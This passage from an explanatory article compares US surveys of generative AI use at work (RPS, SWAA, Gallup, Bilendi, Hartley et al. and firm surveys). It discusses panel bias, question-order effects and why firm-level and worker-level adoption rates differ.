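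To separate the two, Bick and colleagues predict how much a worker uses AI on their other tasks from how often different people use it for those tasks, which doesn't depend on that worker's own enthusiasm. Controlling for broad occupation, they estimate that someone who uses AI for all their other tasks is 55 percentage points more likely to use it for the remaining one than someone who uses it for none. This supports the learning explanation, provided that keen workers don't end up with more tasks suited to AI than others in the same broad occupation. Bick and colleagues expect AI use to deepen as more workers gain experience. If it does, groups that started early could keep using AI for more tasks, even if other groups catch up in the share who use it at all.

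Employers may account for some of the remaining differences. In the seven-country survey, 53% of US workers at workplaces with more than 250 employees used AI for their job, compared with 26% at workplaces with fewer than ten. Bick and colleagues find that workers are much more likely to use AI if their employer encourages it or provides a tool, even after adjusting for age, education, sex, occupation, industry and firm size. Training made no clear difference. These are correlations, and some employers may encourage AI because their staff already use it.

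## Do other surveys show the same growth?

Other surveys mostly show that Americans' use of AI at work kept growing into 2026. The polling company Gallup, which recruits its panel by random sampling, found that work use rose about as fast as in the RPS. Bick and colleagues also surveyed another panel, where work use in early 2026 matched the RPS level but had risen less since mid-2025. One group of economists, however, found that work use leveled off during 2025.

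### Do panel members use AI more than other people?

The main doubt about the RPS is whether people who sign up for online surveys use AI more than otherwise similar people who don't. The survey's weights can't correct for such a difference.

The online appendix to the journal article contains a hint of this. Bick and colleagues compare the college graduates in their sample with those in a large Census Bureau survey and find that the most over-represented major is computing, mathematics and statistics. Weighting only slightly improves the match on majors.

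To test the panel, the researchers added their AI questions to the Survey of Working Arrangements and Attitudes (SWAA) in December 2024. The SWAA is a monthly online survey that uses a different commercial provider. The rates below are those first published, before the revision.

| | RPS, August and November 2024 | SWAA, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 39.6% | 40.7% |
| For work | 26.5% | 27.1% |
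| Outside work | 33.7% | 35.5% |
| For work, every workday | 9.0% | 6.6% |

Adoption rates in the two surveys differ by less than two percentage points, although daily use at work was clearly lower in the SWAA. Bick and colleagues weighted both samples by the RPS method because the SWAA's own weights implied far too few employed people. The comparison therefore tests for differences between the panels, not between the weighting methods.

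The RPS and SWAA rates agreed to within about a point, which shows that the RPS rates were not peculiar to one company's panel. But SWAA respondents also take surveys online, so both samples could lean toward people who like technology. Both groups also answered the questions in the old order, which lowered reported use by more than five points.

In February 2024, Pew Research Center surveyed people from a random sample of postal addresses, including people without internet access, and found that 27% of adults aged 18 to 64 had ever used ChatGPT. The RPS figure in late 2024 was 29%. Bick and colleagues took the closeness of the two figures as evidence against a large bias in the RPS panel.

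The revision has since raised the RPS figure to 32.3%, five points above Pew's. The gap could reflect growth rather than bias, because the RPS interviews took place six to nine months later and AI use was growing quickly. Overall use later grew by 10 points a year, and at that rate five points is about six months' growth. But Pew counted anyone who had ever tried ChatGPT, while the RPS asked people which products they use, so Pew's question should have given the higher rate if the dates had been the same. The comparison makes a very large bias unlikely, but a bias of several points is still possible.

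Lack of internet access is a minor part of the problem, since 96.8% of people aged 18 to 64 lived in a household with internet access in 2022, according to Bick and colleagues. The larger concern is that online survey-takers may differ from other internet users.

### The same level on another panel, but less growth

The survey of the United States and six European countries provides a later check on this growth. Bick and colleagues ran it through Bilendi, another commercial provider that recruits its panel online. They interviewed about 5,000 people per country between May 21 and June 18, 2025, and about 3,000 per country between January 19 and February 2, 2026.

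| US workers using generative AI for their job | Seven-country survey | RPS |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | about 39% | 35.1% (May) |
| Early 2026 | 43% | 43.4% (February) |
| Rise | 3.6 points | 8.3 points |

The RPS and the seven-country survey show almost identical rates in early 2026, but the RPS shows more than twice as much growth. Its rise is 4.7 points larger, and the margin of error on that difference is about 3.2 points before weighting, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The seven-country survey's higher age limit and its exclusion of people absent from work don't explain it either, because both apply in each round.

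The correction for question order may explain part of the surveys' disagreement in 2025. As Bick and colleagues describe it, the seven-country questionnaire goes straight from the definition of generative AI to the question about using it for work. The RPS still used the old order in May 2025, so its 35.1% depends on a correction. If that correction was too small, the RPS overstates growth in use at work since then. The Bilendi samples may also have differed between rounds in ways that weighting didn't correct. Neither survey needed a correction by early 2026, so their agreement at 43% is more informative than their disagreement in 2025.

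Rates in the six European countries in 2026 averaged 32%, ranging from 26% in Italy to 36% in the United Kingdom. The European rates are similar to those in an official household survey run by national statistical agencies. This is some evidence that online panels can measure AI use reasonably well, but the comparison covers Bilendi's European panels, not the Qualtrics panel in the United States.

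### Gallup finds a higher rate and similar growth

Gallup's employee survey is the best independent check on growth, because Gallup recruits its panel members at random and its samples are several times larger. Kemp (2026), *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, reports that half of the 23,717 employees Gallup surveyed between February 4 and 19, 2026 said they used AI in their role, up from 46% a quarter earlier. Kemp (2026), *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, reports that the share reached 52% in the second quarter.

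| | Gallup | RPS, for work |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 46% | 40.7% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 50% | 43.4% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52% | 45.2% |

Gallup's rate is five to seven points higher throughout, which is unsurprising because it counts more kinds of use. Gallup asks about AI in general, while the RPS asks about generative AI. Gallup also includes anyone who uses AI at work at least a few times a year, and someone who uses it that rarely might answer no to the RPS question "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The populations also differ, since Gallup surveys employees of organizations and has no upper age limit.

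Over these two quarters, AI use at work rose by 6 percentage points in Gallup's data and 4.5 in the RPS. These increases are close, given rounding and sampling error.

Gallup and the RPS also found matching levels of daily use, which leaves less room for interpretation. In fall 2025, 12% of employed adults told Gallup that they used AI at work every day, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In the November RPS, 12% of workers had used generative AI every workday of the previous week, according to Allen. By August 2026, Gallup's daily figure had risen to 16% and its broadest measure to 53%, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The broadest measure was 21% in 2023, when Gallup first asked.

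Gallup recruits its panel members at random instead of drawing on people who went looking for paid surveys, so the similar growth it found in AI use is hard to attribute to a peculiarity of opt-in panels. Random recruitment still leaves some bias, because people have to accept the invitation and fill in web surveys, and those who dislike computers may refuse.

### A survey in which work use leveled off

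The survey that differs most from the RPS is in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026). It covered about 25,000 US workers in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026. The share of workers using generative AI at work reached about 30% in early 2025, then settled in the mid-to-high 30s for the rest of the year, with a decline toward the end. In the RPS, the share rose from 32.7% in February to 40.7% in November.

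The question about work use is identical in both surveys, but the questions before it differ. Hartley and colleagues first ask whether people have heard of generative AI, then whether they have ever used it, and end the interview for anyone who says no to either. This is close to the order the RPS abandoned. If it lowers reported use as much as Bick and colleagues' experiment suggests, the RPS rate of 40.7% for November 2025 would have been about 36.6%. That falls within Hartley and colleagues' range, so the two surveys' levels don't really conflict. Hartley and colleagues also include workers over 65, who probably use AI less.

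The trends do conflict. Question order is a poor explanation for why use stops growing, because the order stays the same. Sampling may be a better one. Hartley and colleagues draw respondents at random from a commercial panel rather than from all workers. They weight by age, sex, education and race but not by occupation, so a wave that happened to include fewer managers or programmers would show lower AI use even if nobody had stopped using it.

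They suggest that interest in AI tools really did level off, and point to falling Google searches for "ChatGPT" and "Gemini". Searches are weak evidence about use at work, because regular users open an app or a bookmark instead of searching for the product's name.

Their March 2026 wave is also harder to compare with the earlier ones. From that wave on, before the questions about using AI, they asked everyone how likely they were to lose their job to it. Thinking about being replaced could affect how people answer the questions about use. The change can't explain the decline in late 2025, which came before it.

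Earlier versions of the paper put work use at 46% in June and July 2025. Comparing that figure with the mid-to-high 30s in the July 2026 version suggests a steep fall, but the newer version does not report one. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026), which tracks all three surveys, still lists Hartley and colleagues' result as a decrease and describes the other two as rising toward 50%.

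Generative AI use more likely than not kept growing, given Gallup's larger, randomly recruited samples. How fast it grew in the second half of 2025 is less certain, since the seven-country survey also found a smaller rise than the RPS.

### How 18%, 41% and 78% can all be right

Surveys of businesses seem to disagree with the RPS even more. Allen compares three figures for late 2025:

- **18% of firms** used AI, according to the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey.
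- **41% of workers** used generative AI for their job, according to the RPS.
- **78% of the workforce** was employed at firms that used AI, according to the Survey of Business Uncertainty, in which the Atlanta Fed questions executives.

In the first figure, a two-person bakery and a national bank each count as one firm. The third figure counts every employee of the bank, including those who never use AI. A hypothetical economy with ten firms and 400 workers shows how much the results can differ because of this.

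| | Workers | Does the firm use AI? | Workers who use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large firm | 310 | Yes | 155 |
| One small firm | 10 | Yes | 5 |
| Eight small firms | 80 | No | 0 |
| **Total** | **400** | **2 of 10 firms** | **160** |

Here 20% of firms use AI, 40% of workers use it, and 80% of workers have an employer that uses it.

In Allen's figures, 95% of US firms have fewer than 50 employees, but those firms employ only about 27% of workers. If every larger firm used AI and no smaller one did, 5% of firms would use AI, but they would employ nearly three-quarters of workers.

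Firm size explains only part of the difference. Bick and colleagues note that the executives' figure falls only from 78% to 69% without weighting by employment. One reason it stays high is that more than a quarter of the respondents come from firms with at least 250 employees, which make up under 1% of US firms. The executives also answer a question about their own AI use first, which may lead some to count personal use as the firm's.

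The Census figure may be too low. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", which left out firms that used it only for marketing or accounting. In early 2025, 7% of US firms said yes to that question. Bick and colleagues used data from European firms, which answer both this kind of question and a broader one, to project that 34% of US firms used AI for some purpose.

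When the Census Bureau broadened its question to cover "any of its business functions", the rate was only 17%. Bick and colleagues think this is still an undercount, partly because the European survey lists specific technologies, while the Census question gives only a few examples. The Census question also covers just the previous two weeks. Their 34% figure is a projection that assumes US firms follow the European pattern, so it is more a reason to doubt the Census figure than a replacement for it.

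Some employees also use AI without their employer's knowledge, which would raise the rates workers report above those firms report. Allen doubts that this is still a major cause of the gap, because so many executives now say their firms use AI. In *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues also attribute most of the difference between worker and firm surveys to measurement.

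### Unnoticed use and overstated use

Bick and colleagues treat their rates of generative AI use as a lower bound because people may overlook AI built into other products, such as the summaries above Google results.

Two polls suggest that question wording greatly affects the results. According to Brookings' *How are Americans using AI*, 28% of adults told the polling company YouGov in 2025 that they used AI tools at least once a week. In a Pew survey, 57% said they interacted with AI at least several times a week. "Interacting" with AI can include recommendations and automated customer service, so much of the difference probably comes from AI that isn't generative. People do notice some AI built into other software, since 15.8% of respondents in the revised RPS results for late 2024 named embedded products such as Microsoft Copilot among the AI tools they used.

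Surveys can also overstate AI use. Some respondents may count software that isn't generative AI, or say yes because using AI seems modern. Allen suggests that security worries initially gave people answering for firms a reason to keep quiet about AI, but that executives may now feel pressure to report it. Workers may feel some of this pressure too, although they have less reason to exaggerate in a questionnaire that their employer doesn't see.

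The rates are therefore a lower bound only if unnoticed use outweighs both overstated use and any overrepresentation in the panel of people who like technology. That seems plausible if use is defined broadly enough to include AI search summaries. It is less clear for deliberate chatbot use, which people are unlikely to overlook.

These errors can also distort measured growth. If people learn to recognize AI in software they already use, reported use will rise without any change in what they do. If more AI moves into the background of ordinary software, actual use will grow faster than reported use.
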